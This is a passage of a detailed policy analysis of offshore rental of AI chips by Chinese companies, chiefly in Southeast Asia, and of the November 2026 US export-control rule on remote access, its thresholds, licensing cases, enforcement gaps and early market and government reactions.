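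The low case is Nusajaya's 473 megawatts plus about 330 megawatts for all other AI sites in the four countries combined. In the high case, two thirds of Johor's contracted capacity is running AI chips, and other places add nearly 500 megawatts.

The leased share is based on DayOne's accounts, which show that one customer, presumably ByteDance, provided 69% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If that customer also uses 69% of Nusajaya's power and is the region's only restricted customer, it uses about 326 megawatts, or 40% of the low case's total. The high case assumes that the 69% share applies to the whole region. The last input is Epoch AI's ratio for H100s in the low case and for B300s in the high case.

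The low case is probably too low. It assumes that every hall holds H100s, although most of Nusajaya opened in 2026, when newer chips were available. Using Epoch AI's estimate of the actual mix of chips at Nusajaya would raise the low case to about 400,000. The high case matches the top of ChinaTalk's range, even though ChinaTalk also counted rentals in Europe, the United States and the rest of Asia. A central figure of around 600,000 for Southeast Asia would fit well with a worldwide total of about one million.

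The weakest assumption is about DayOne's largest customer. Reuters only presumed that it was ByteDance, and DayOne's revenue as a landlord doesn't show who owns the servers. If ByteDance had installed its own chips in those halls, those chips would not count as rented.

### China's own chips and the leading US companies

ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 1.8 million H100e on its own territory, of which 904,000 came from domestic manufacturers, 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smugglers. Offshore rental adds 57% to that. Grunewald concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half of China's computing power, and ChinaTalk's figures put the share slightly above half. The Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100e in October. If Grunewald's share applies to that total and a million H100e are rented, about 1.2 million would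 be smuggled, which is within the range implied by SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts.

Official Chinese statistics are a weak check on these numbers. The state newspaper *Global Times* reported 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025 (*China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). That equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's count of chips in the country, if the government measured 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 800,000 if it measured 8-bit arithmetic. The official total had passed 2.45 million petaflops by the end of July 2026, according to ServerNews (*Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, 2026).

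Domestic production cannot quickly replace the rented chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's chips also do less computing per megawatt. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes one of China's largest data center campuses, in Inner Mongolia, with up to 286 megawatts for AI. The campus has about 60% of Nusajaya's electrical capacity but a smaller share of its computing power. It has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

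A million H100e is more than the roughly 660,000 that xAI owned at the end of 2025, but it is small compared with what the largest American companies have. Epoch AI estimates that Google has acquired almost 4 million H100e of its own TPU chips, not counting its Nvidia chips. Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Epoch AI). Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

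Offshore rental does not bring China close to the United States in total computing power. It matters more to individual companies, because Chinese developers share a small national total and can rent the newest chips, which they cannot easily buy.

### Which models came from offshore chips

The best-supported cases are still Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. An unnamed data-center executive in Singapore called offshore training "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want to use the best hardware and comply with the rules, according to TechSpot. People in the industry told Caijing that the practice had become common. These accounts make it likely that some leading Chinese models depended at least partly on rented chips.

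The claim about Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that set off BIS's review in August 2026, is more specific. Caijing reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had used a cluster of GB300s in Thailand to train its models. He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale, which means training its own model on that model's answers. Kratsios named both the country and the chip, so he may well have seen intelligence or company records, but he published neither.

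Other evidence suggests that Moonshot got computing power elsewhere. Bloomberg found Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China. According to Grunewald's summary, the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. They are stronger evidence than a social media post because they name the parties to a transaction. But they would be evidence of smuggled chips, not offshore rental, and they do not connect the servers to K3. In November 2026, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, in Tom's Hardware, described the company's search for Nvidia chips in Europe, mainly for inference. The search shows that Moonshot needed more capacity, but not where K3 was trained.

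The quality of K3 doesn't settle the matter either, because a good model is weak evidence of a large hidden cluster. A developer can get further with fewer chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training, yet Chinese models trail by only around six and a half months. It gives distillation as a major reason for the small gap.

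K3 may not have needed a large cluster anyway. Suppose it activates 100 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token and trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 40 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

About 4,600 GB300s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could do that in two months, using roughly 9 megawatts. Failed runs and experiments would add to the total, perhaps several times over. Even so, Thailand has ample capacity for such a cluster, so Kratsios's claim is physically plausible. The 4,600 chips are equivalent to about 12,000 H100e, or around 1% of ChinaTalk's rental estimate, so the cluster could train a leading model without noticeably changing the national totals.

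## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a license to supply data centers that provide restricted customers with an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. A supplier that sent 4,600 GB300s to Thailand for Moonshot to rent would now need a license, because the chips have an aggregate TPP of about 276 million.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change through an interim final rule. The rule took effect on publication, but the agency can still revise it in response to comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is 132 pages long and that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior notice and comment.

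BIS issued the rule but apparently did not write it. Its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Before the release, The Information had reported that the Commerce Department was finalizing the rule. Both accounts can be true, since BIS still had to issue the rule under its own powers. BIS licensing officers now have to apply a text that other parts of the government drafted.

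The rule refers to "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". A footnote attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The change is only in vocabulary, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is the same kind of chip that BIS already controlled. Applying the rule doesn't require deciding whether a tenant's model is superintelligent.

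### The new end-use control

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will give restricted customers access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c).

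The rule applies to data centers in any foreign country, depending on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Johnson describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, but chips bound for those countries already needed a license, and a rule limited to them would not cover offshore rental. The rule apparently does not cover data centers in the United States, because delivering a chip to one is not an export.

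The threshold is low compared with the clusters that Chinese companies have rented:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 B300s

Three full racks of GB300s, with 72 chips each, are enough to exceed it. All four of the best-known rentals would have been well above it.

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
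| The hard-drive case, Malaysia | 2,400, if all were H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 GB200s | 92 million | 8 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

A tenant just below the threshold can still do useful work. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about four months to perform the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's V3, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlled weights. BIS says it is targeting levels of computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models. A limit of this size leaves room for universities, small developers and companies that adapt existing models.

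Aggregate TPP measures computing speed, not the total amount of computing a customer uses over time. On a literal reading of the rule, a tenant could use 700 H100s for five years without reaching the threshold, while a tenant that used 1,000 for a weekend would exceed it.

### What counts toward the threshold

An operator can't avoid the control by dividing a tenant's chips between two connected buildings. The 12 million threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company uses 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Batam, and the operator runs the two sites as one system, the total is about 12.6 million and the control applies. If the sites work independently, each is at about half the threshold.

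It is less clear how to count several tenants. BIS says the control covers access for "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". An operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each using 400 H100s in the same hall, would be wise to count all 800 chips together.

Read literally, the license requirement also seems to cover all advanced chips destined for a data center that serves restricted customers above the threshold, including chips those customers don't use. A supplier could therefore need a license for servers intended for a local bank because ByteDance rents others in the same building. This would explain why Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

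The rule covers both direct and indirect access. If an operator leases 1,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller that sublets them to Alibaba, the control still applies. It also applies to a local subsidiary like the one in Kuala Lumpur, because its ultimate parent is in China. The rule covers computing power provided "for" a restricted customer as well, which probably includes any provided to a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

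BIS also closed a loophole for foreign-made equipment. A product made abroad can normally fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Suppose a Malaysian manufacturer builds a $10 million prefabricated data hall containing $2 million of US-origin chips. The chips make up 20% of the hall's value, so it might pass this test. Under section 744.24, however, the chips remain controlled even inside the hall if the company sending it knows about the prohibited use.

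### Knowledge and later changes of use

As with the headquarters test, a supplier's duty depends on what it knows when it ships. But BIS now expects suppliers and data centers to investigate. In May 2025 it only recommended checks on cloud providers, whereas the new rule describes "robust due diligence" on customers as part of complying with the control.

The supplier has to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of a customer by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau, though under the license test a customer is restricted only if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. A Chinese investor with 30% of a Singapore start-up would not usually make the start-up a restricted customer, but the supplier would still have to find out about the investor, and might discover in the process who really controls the company.

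Most data centers sign new tenants after their chips arrive, so a control on shipments alone would be easy to avoid. BIS therefore used the EAR's existing concept of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in how someone uses an item. If a data center starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to a company that took no part in the original export.

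This approach lets BIS require a license for a lease without treating computing power as an export, so it did not have to withdraw its 2009 letter. In most cases, a provider that rents a few servers to a Chinese company is still selling an unregulated service. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule materially narrows the agency's old position without entirely overturning it.

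### Licenses, recommender systems and the 90 days

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. If an independent Malaysian operator bought B200s to lease to ByteDance, BIS would consider the application on its merits, whereas it would apply a presumption of denial if ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary tried to buy the same chips itself. BIS could still refuse every large lease.

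BIS might ask for terms like those in the January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200 sales to China, which makes recipients screen their remote users. A Malaysian operator could agree to name its tenant, report subleases and let inspectors see its usage records. The government would then know more about a licensed lease than it did about earlier leases.

Section 744.24 requires no license for commercial recommender systems, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, so ByteDance can use it for TikTok's video feed but not for training Doubao. It is harder for the operator to claim, because the operator has to know what its tenant is running, and the same chips can switch from one job to the other within minutes.

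Data centers that were serving restricted customers above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November to get a license to continue. The rule gives this period to existing providers, although Johnson says it applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Some shipments already on their way qualify for a separate 30-day grace period.

The deadline of 17 February 2027 is for obtaining a license, not just applying for one. An operator that misses it and keeps serving its tenant will "face future export restrictions". This wording is odd because BIS normally treats unlicensed activity as a violation with civil or criminal penalties. BIS may have avoided that language because continuing an old lease involves no new shipment and arguably no change of use. Losing access to future chips would still hurt most operators.

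### Licenses for five countries

The second control depends on where the chips go. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, even if no Chinese company will use them. The requirement therefore covers even a single H100 server for a hospital in Kuala Lumpur. BIS justifies it by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which refers to smuggling, not rental.

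Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this second control. The supplier must report the transactions, monthly according to Stan. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American company still needs permission to provide large amounts of computing power to a Chinese tenant.

| Who receives the chips | No restricted customers above the threshold | Restricted customers above the threshold |
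|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | License because of the destination | License on both grounds |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | No license, but the supplier reports | License under section 744.24 |
| Indian operator in India | No license | License under section 744.24 |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in any of these countries | License under the headquarters test | License under the headquarters test, and under section 744.24 |

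The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and its possible responses include restricting imports, moving the country to a less favorable country group, and blacklisting the companies involved. India could therefore lose its place in the favored group A:5, even though it is not one of the five listed countries.

### What remains of the diffusion rule

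BIS used the same document to repeal most of the diffusion rule, eighteen months after promising not to enforce it. The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions, and the classification for model weights (4E091). BIS also restored the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the worldwide requirement had absorbed.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that the diffusion rule was also meant to restrict China's access to computing power through offshore data centers. That rule relied largely on limiting the number of chips in each host country, while the new rule sets no quotas and restricts access according to who the tenants are. The new rule is much stricter in one respect, because section 744.24 covers both training and inference, whereas the diffusion rule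 let approved operators rent servers to Chinese companies for inference. But without 4E091, a Chinese company that trains a model abroad needs no US license to bring the weights home, however large the training run was.

BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule that matter for the new controls. The first is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Under the narrower 2023 version, the EAR might not have covered a server that a Taiwanese company built from Taiwanese-made chips and sent to an independent Indian operator. Under the worldwide version, that server is subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so section 744.24 can apply to it.

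The second is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which is meant for companies that move chips between countries while making them. Shipments to Malaysia, where factories package and test many chips, now require a license, so the exception could be useful there.

The November rule also covers chip factories. When a factory makes an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers unless the factory or the company that packages the chip can show otherwise. The rule allows fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country whose chip imports need a license. BIS wants to stop companies from certain countries from avoiding the controls by ordering chips of their own design from factories elsewhere. The license requirement now includes the five new countries, so the stricter version also applies to genuine chip designers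 in Singapore.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster considers these claims contestable. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension" of existing controls, which it summarizes as requiring a license to export advanced chips *for* companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. A dispute could depend on what "for" means. Indosat reportedly ordered its 32 racks only after securing INF Tech as a customer, so BIS could argue that the racks were for INF Tech from the start, even though Indosat owned them.

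Operators have a good answer to that argument. BIS had told the industry since 2009 that computing power was a service, and when it wrote the headquarters test in 2023, it asked for comments on Chinese cloud customers instead of regulating them. If the old test had already covered servers bought for a Chinese tenant, BIS would have had much less need to extend it with section 744.24. The 90-day period also fits better with the view that existing leases were lawful, although BIS can give a violator time to comply without conceding that.

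The May 2026 guidance, which let "bona fide" operators keep using chips they already had, offers only limited protection. It covers chips that may have arrived without a valid license, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, but Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define "bona fide". An operator that ignores the February deadline can hardly rely on the guidance.

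Past leases are riskiest where the Chinese tenant's payments covered most of the cost of the servers, as Alibaba's prepayments may have done in the Megaspeed case. An operator that bought standard servers with its own money and later found a Chinese tenant has a much stronger defense.

### A Malaysian operator that serves ByteDance

Aolani, for example, was by its own account operating about $100 million worth of hardware in March 2026. At $270,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, that is roughly 370 servers with an aggregate TPP of 47 million. If ByteDance rents all of them, it is renting almost four times the threshold amount.

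Aolani needs a license to continue the lease after 17 February 2027. It could instead reduce ByteDance's share to fewer than 95 servers, about a quarter of the total, and rent the rest to customers without a Chinese parent. Moving some of ByteDance's servers to a second building would not remove the need for a license if the two sites worked as one.

The supplier of the planned 36,000 B200s needs a license on two grounds. The first is that Malaysia is one of the five listed countries, and Aolani does not qualify for the American exemption because its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. The second is that the supplier knows about ByteDance. Even if ByteDance used 30,000 of the chips only to recommend videos, the other 6,000 would have a combined TPP of 216 million, 18 times the threshold. If ByteDance used all the chips for recommendations, the supplier would still need a license because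 of Malaysia.

### A US cloud company in Johor

Suppose an American cloud company orders 20,000 B300s for its own data center in Johor, to serve Malaysian banks and American software companies. The supplier needs no license but has to report the shipment. An independent Malaysian competitor with the same customers would have to wait for BIS's approval, which gives the American company a considerable advantage.

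A year later Alibaba asks to rent 5,000 of the chips for training. Those 5,000 have an aggregate TPP of 300 million, so the cloud company must get a license before it provides them. If it had agreed to the lease before the chips arrived and the supplier had known, the supplier would have needed a license too. An American company that had such a tenant before the rule came out faces the same February deadline as Aolani.

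Large cloud companies also have to work out how much computing power their many smaller Chinese customers use in total. These companies typically connect several data centers in a region and move work between them, which is close to Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centers. Fifty Chinese customers using 20 H100s each would together reach 15.8 million TPP. If BIS adds customers' use together, the company would need a license even though none of the fifty could train a large model on 20 H100s.

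### An Indian operator with one small Chinese tenant

An independent operator in Mumbai has 10,000 H100s and rents 300 of them to a company from Shenzhen. India is not one of the five countries, and the tenant has access to about 4.7 million TPP, or 40% of the threshold. Neither the supplier nor the operator needs a license, provided the tenant is not doing weapons or military-intelligence work, which requires a license at any amount of computing power.

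Two years later the operator replaces the tenant's chips with the same number of B300s. This gives the tenant access to 18 million TPP, one and a half times the threshold, so the operator needs a license before it makes the change. It could avoid needing one by offering the tenant fewer than 200 B300s, which would still be faster than the 300 old H100s.

If the operator goes ahead with all 300, a supplier that knows about the tenant may also need a license for the operator's next order of advanced chips for the same data center, including chips for Indian customers. If the Shenzhen company buys its own servers and places them in the operator's hall, the supplier needs a license even for a single chip, because the headquarters test has no threshold.

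## Whether the November 2026 rule can hold

BIS would struggle to find out whether the Mumbai operator had given its Shenzhen tenant 180 B300s or 300. It had roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad in 2025, and the Center for a New American Security noted that one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS may have added posts since, but an officer who visited a data center every week would see only about fifty a year, and could not tell from the racks who was using them. The visits can also depend on the operator's goodwill, as the voluntary check on Megaspeed in June 2025 did.

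The rule will therefore work only if operators, suppliers and banks do most of the enforcement. By early December 2026, some of them were already doing more than the rule requires.

### What an operator could lose

An operator that ignores the rule keeps its chips but may not be able to get more. Large clusters need constant repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about four times a day. Not every fault requires a new chip, but a cluster of that size would soon shrink without spare parts. A tenant that wants to train leading models will also want newer chips within two or three years. Washington has less leverage over software, because much of the software Nvidia's chips need is free to download, though the operator would lose paid licenses and technical support.

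The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List and to impose "temporary export prohibitions" on them. These prohibitions are presumably the denial orders it already uses, which cut a company off from all goods subject to the EAR for up to 180 days at a time. A government that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions, among other penalties.

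The threat to blacklist a single operator is believable because it would do the United States very little harm. But restricting imports from Malaysia would also hurt the American chip companies that package and test their products there. The rule's summary does not specify how much evasion a government can tolerate before facing such measures.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. BIS can learn more from records of end users than from a site visit, and an operator that falsifies them risks being exposed by its auditors, lenders or disgruntled employees. Operators also cannot easily challenge the rule in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

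The threat has less effect on an operator that has little to gain by complying. A Malaysian operator now needs a license for any order of advanced chips, Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipments to the country, and the operator's bank may have frozen its loan. If these conditions last a year, evicting a Chinese tenant will look like a pure loss. That loss could be enormous for a company like DayOne, which got 84.3% of its revenue from its two largest customers in the first half of 2026, according to 황. BIS could give such operators a reason to comply by quickly approving orders from those with no large Chinese tenants.

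### Gaps in the rule

A large lease still needs a license if it moves from Johor to Mumbai or Tokyo. But BIS is less likely to notice the lease there, because it does not receive an application for every shipment to India or Japan, as it now does for Malaysia.

Two days before BIS released the rule, 황 relayed a report by The Information that officials planned to include Norway and South Africa, but neither is on the final list of five countries. Garcia Herrero (2026) mentions in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that ByteDance has data centers in Finland, which the rule may cover, and that some deals in Japan are already under review. ByteDance therefore has options outside the five countries, although a new data center takes a year or more to build and still needs Nvidia's chips.

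The United States itself may be the least restricted host. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad, and the November rule apparently did not change this. The Remote Access Security Act could change it. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as meant to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export controls. For now, BIS has more power over a lease in Johor than over the same lease in Texas. But a Chinese developer that moved to Texas would take a large political risk, and American intelligence agencies could watch its work more easily.

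A tenant could easily abuse the exemption for recommender systems. Suppose ByteDance rents 10,000 B300s to recommend videos. It would exceed the threshold by using slightly more than 200 of them, or 2%, to train a language model. Power and network readings might reveal a long training run on thousands of chips, but probably not one on 200. The technical distinction between recommender systems and language models is also becoming less clear, since some companies now build recommender systems from the same kind of neural network as chatbots. BIS could ask tenants for usage records, but it would need people who can interpret them.

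The exemption for American companies is narrower, since they still need a license to serve a large Chinese tenant. In the version 황 describes, they would have had to block remote access from China to qualify. The final rule drops that condition, so BIS will get reports of where the chips went but may not learn who rented them. This is probably tolerable, because an American cloud company has far more to lose than it could earn from one customer.

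BIS can do little about chips already abroad. Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s before the rule, and an operator that keeps serving them after February can do so until its machines fail. But most of the rule's potential effect is on growth. The Institute for Progress expected rented computing power to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, which Garcia Herrero gives as 32% of China's total. That implies a total of about 8.75 million:

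| Rented computing power at the end of 2027 | China's total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million H100e, as forecast | 8.75 million | – |
| 1 million, with no growth | 6.95 million | 21% |
| None | 5.95 million | 32% |

Stopping only new leases would therefore have almost two thirds of the effect of ending all rental, if China could not replace the missing chips another way.

Generous licensing is a more serious weakness, because it would undermine the rule without any evasion. BIS reviews applications case by case, the same policy it adopted in January 2026 when it began to allow H200 sales to China. The government can tighten or loosen this policy without changing the rule. It also has a reason to bargain, because China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The rule came out as President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, and Garcia Herrero thinks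 the rule's future depends on talks before the two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.

The US has traded away an export control before. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with China. A license for ByteDance would be an even easier concession, since BIS does not usually publish licenses.

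Chips from outside the United States are the weakest threat to the rule for now. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55–75% below an H100. A customer would need 2.2 to 4 of them to replace each H100. Huawei and Cambricon also have to compete with makers of phone and car chips for production at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. Foreign operators would also face US penalties for using Huawei's chips.

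Orders split among unrelated operators are hard to add up because no operator sees the others' customer lists. Hidden ownership can defeat this rule, as it did the headquarters test, because a supplier can act only on what it can learn about a customer's parent.

### What had happened by early December

Chinese companies anticipated the rule. *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (The Business Times, 12 November 2026) reports that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity abroad, and that smaller AI labs were considering approaching the big providers in Southeast Asia. The article describes inquiries, not signed leases. Even a lease signed that week might not have helped, because the 90-day period is for data centers that were already providing the computing power before 19 November. Capacity that a customer had only reserved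 does not seem to qualify.

Nvidia had begun to restrict its customers before the government did. On 7 November, Udinmwen reported Nvidia's demand that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider could keep all its Chinese customers and still meet this requirement by finding enough customers elsewhere. If Chinese customers provided 69% of its revenue, it would have to grow its other revenue to 2.3 times its current level.

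Nvidia's condition and the BIS threshold also restrict different companies. A provider with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and roughly satisfy Nvidia, although that is almost 25 times what BIS allows without a license. A provider that rented all its 150 B300s to one Chinese start-up would be below the BIS threshold but would not meet Nvidia's condition. The condition makes providers less dependent on China, which is useful if they later have to drop a tenant, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on computing power.

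Suppliers became much stricter after the rule came out. Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments, and Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that they cannot ship servers already on order. The rule allows some shipments that were already on their way to arrive by 21 December, and it lets suppliers apply for licenses for the rest. The halt therefore goes further than the rule requires, and it also affects operators with no Chinese tenants.

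Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They may struggle to sell them locally, because a sale between Malaysian companies now needs a license, while a sale to an American company does not. Some of the chips that ByteDance and others used to rent could therefore end up with American cloud companies.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of SemiAnalysis's research, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, that would cover about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100e, which is around 40% of the best estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. But the figure combines cancellations with delays, and a delayed contract could resume as soon as BIS grants a license. The summary also does not break the figure down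 by customer, so some of the business may not involve Chinese tenants.

Banks have put loans for related projects on hold, as Aolani's lenders did. Their caution matters more in Southeast Asia than it would in the United States, where the largest cloud companies can fund much of their own construction. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans for data centers in the region since 2023, with Southeast Asian banks providing 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Chinese banks could replace some of the other lenders. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion toward a single loan to ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centers in Southeast Asia. Such loans can pay for land and buildings, but American chips would still require a license.

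Neither BIS nor any operator appears to have announced a license application or approval under section 744.24 by 5 December. US rules give the agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and that period pauses while BIS waits for more information. An application that BIS registered on 19 November could legally take until 17 February, the day of the deadline. An operator that applied on 1 December might not hear until March. BIS will have to decide faster than the rules require, extend the deadline or tolerate leases whose applications are still pending.

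### How governments and the industry answered

None of the host governments has publicly agreed to enforce the limit on Chinese tenants. Malaysia came closest on 18 November, when it said data centers had to comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But its trade ministry has also said Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The two statements are compatible if Malaysia expects companies to obey US law but leaves enforcement to Washington.

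Singapore's government said on 16 November that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The next day, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government would work to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Teo stressed that leading American AI companies continue to expand in Singapore. Singapore seems to want easier treatment for its own companies more than a dispute over Chinese tenants.

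Thailand gave the most cooperative answer. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centers, to keep the country from becoming a hub for sending chips on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects. Both statements appear in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Brazil's position has attracted much less coverage.

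| Host | Public answer in November 2026 | What it has undertaken to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Data centers must comply with the US rules | Its own permits for moving chips out of the country |
| Singapore | Studying the rule and talking to Washington | Its own fraud and customs laws |
| Thailand | Prepared for the rule; will check data centers more closely | Scrutiny of chips sent on to China |
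| Indonesia | Reviewing the rule and consulting industry | Nothing new |

These commitments would help against smuggling but not against rental. Washington could ask for more, since every host on the list wants quicker licenses. The UAE accepted security conditions in exchange for chips, and Singapore's request for trusted access suggests it may be open to a similar deal.

China can respond in the trade talks by restricting exports of critical minerals or by asking for licenses as part of a new truce. It can also push its companies toward domestic chips, although that would slow their AI training in the short run.

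Data-center companies have been cautious in public. Serene Nah, who runs the American company Digital Realty in the Asia-Pacific region, pointed out on 17 November that the rule is still interim. Morrison Foerster encourages its clients to comment on the 12 million threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. Raising the threshold would be the easiest way to weaken the rule without appearing to, and operators have until 19 January to ask for it.

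Congress is pushing in the opposite direction. Lawmakers want to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). Tang mentions Senate proposals that would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China. A similar review of section 744.24 licenses would make it harder for a president to trade them away.

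### Where the training might go

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would reverse the arrangement that Alibaba and ByteDance used for their domestic products. The switch makes some sense under the new rule, because training needs one large cluster. A company can serve foreign users from many small, separate data centers, the kind BIS chose not to regulate.

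But the developers would need chips in China to train on. Garcia Herrero estimates that two thirds of the computing power China rents abroad is in Southeast Asia, or about 670,000 H100e if the total is a million. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. BIS would have to let in almost 17 times as many to replace what Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Smugglers could supply some of the difference, and developers do not use all their rented chips for training. Even so, a complete return by February is impossible.

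Garcia Herrero predicts that China will mainly lose training capacity and that its models may take longer to catch up with American ones. She leaves open how quickly Chinese companies will leave Southeast Asia and whether they can find a replacement. Lawyers are preparing their clients for a smaller, licensed rental business. Morrison Foerster advises considering whether to separate Chinese customers' computing power from everyone else's, which would be pointless if the firm expected all of those customers to leave.

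| Outcome | What would show it by 17 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Training returns to China | More H200 licenses and deliveries; higher prices for smuggled chips; Chinese companies keep small leases near foreign users |
| Leases move to other hosts | Chinese tenants take space in existing data centers in Japan, Finland or India; the Commerce Secretary adds countries to the list |
| Rental shrinks | Operators cancel leases and sell chips; American cloud companies take over the halls |
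| Rental continues under license | BIS approves large Chinese tenants or extends the deadline |

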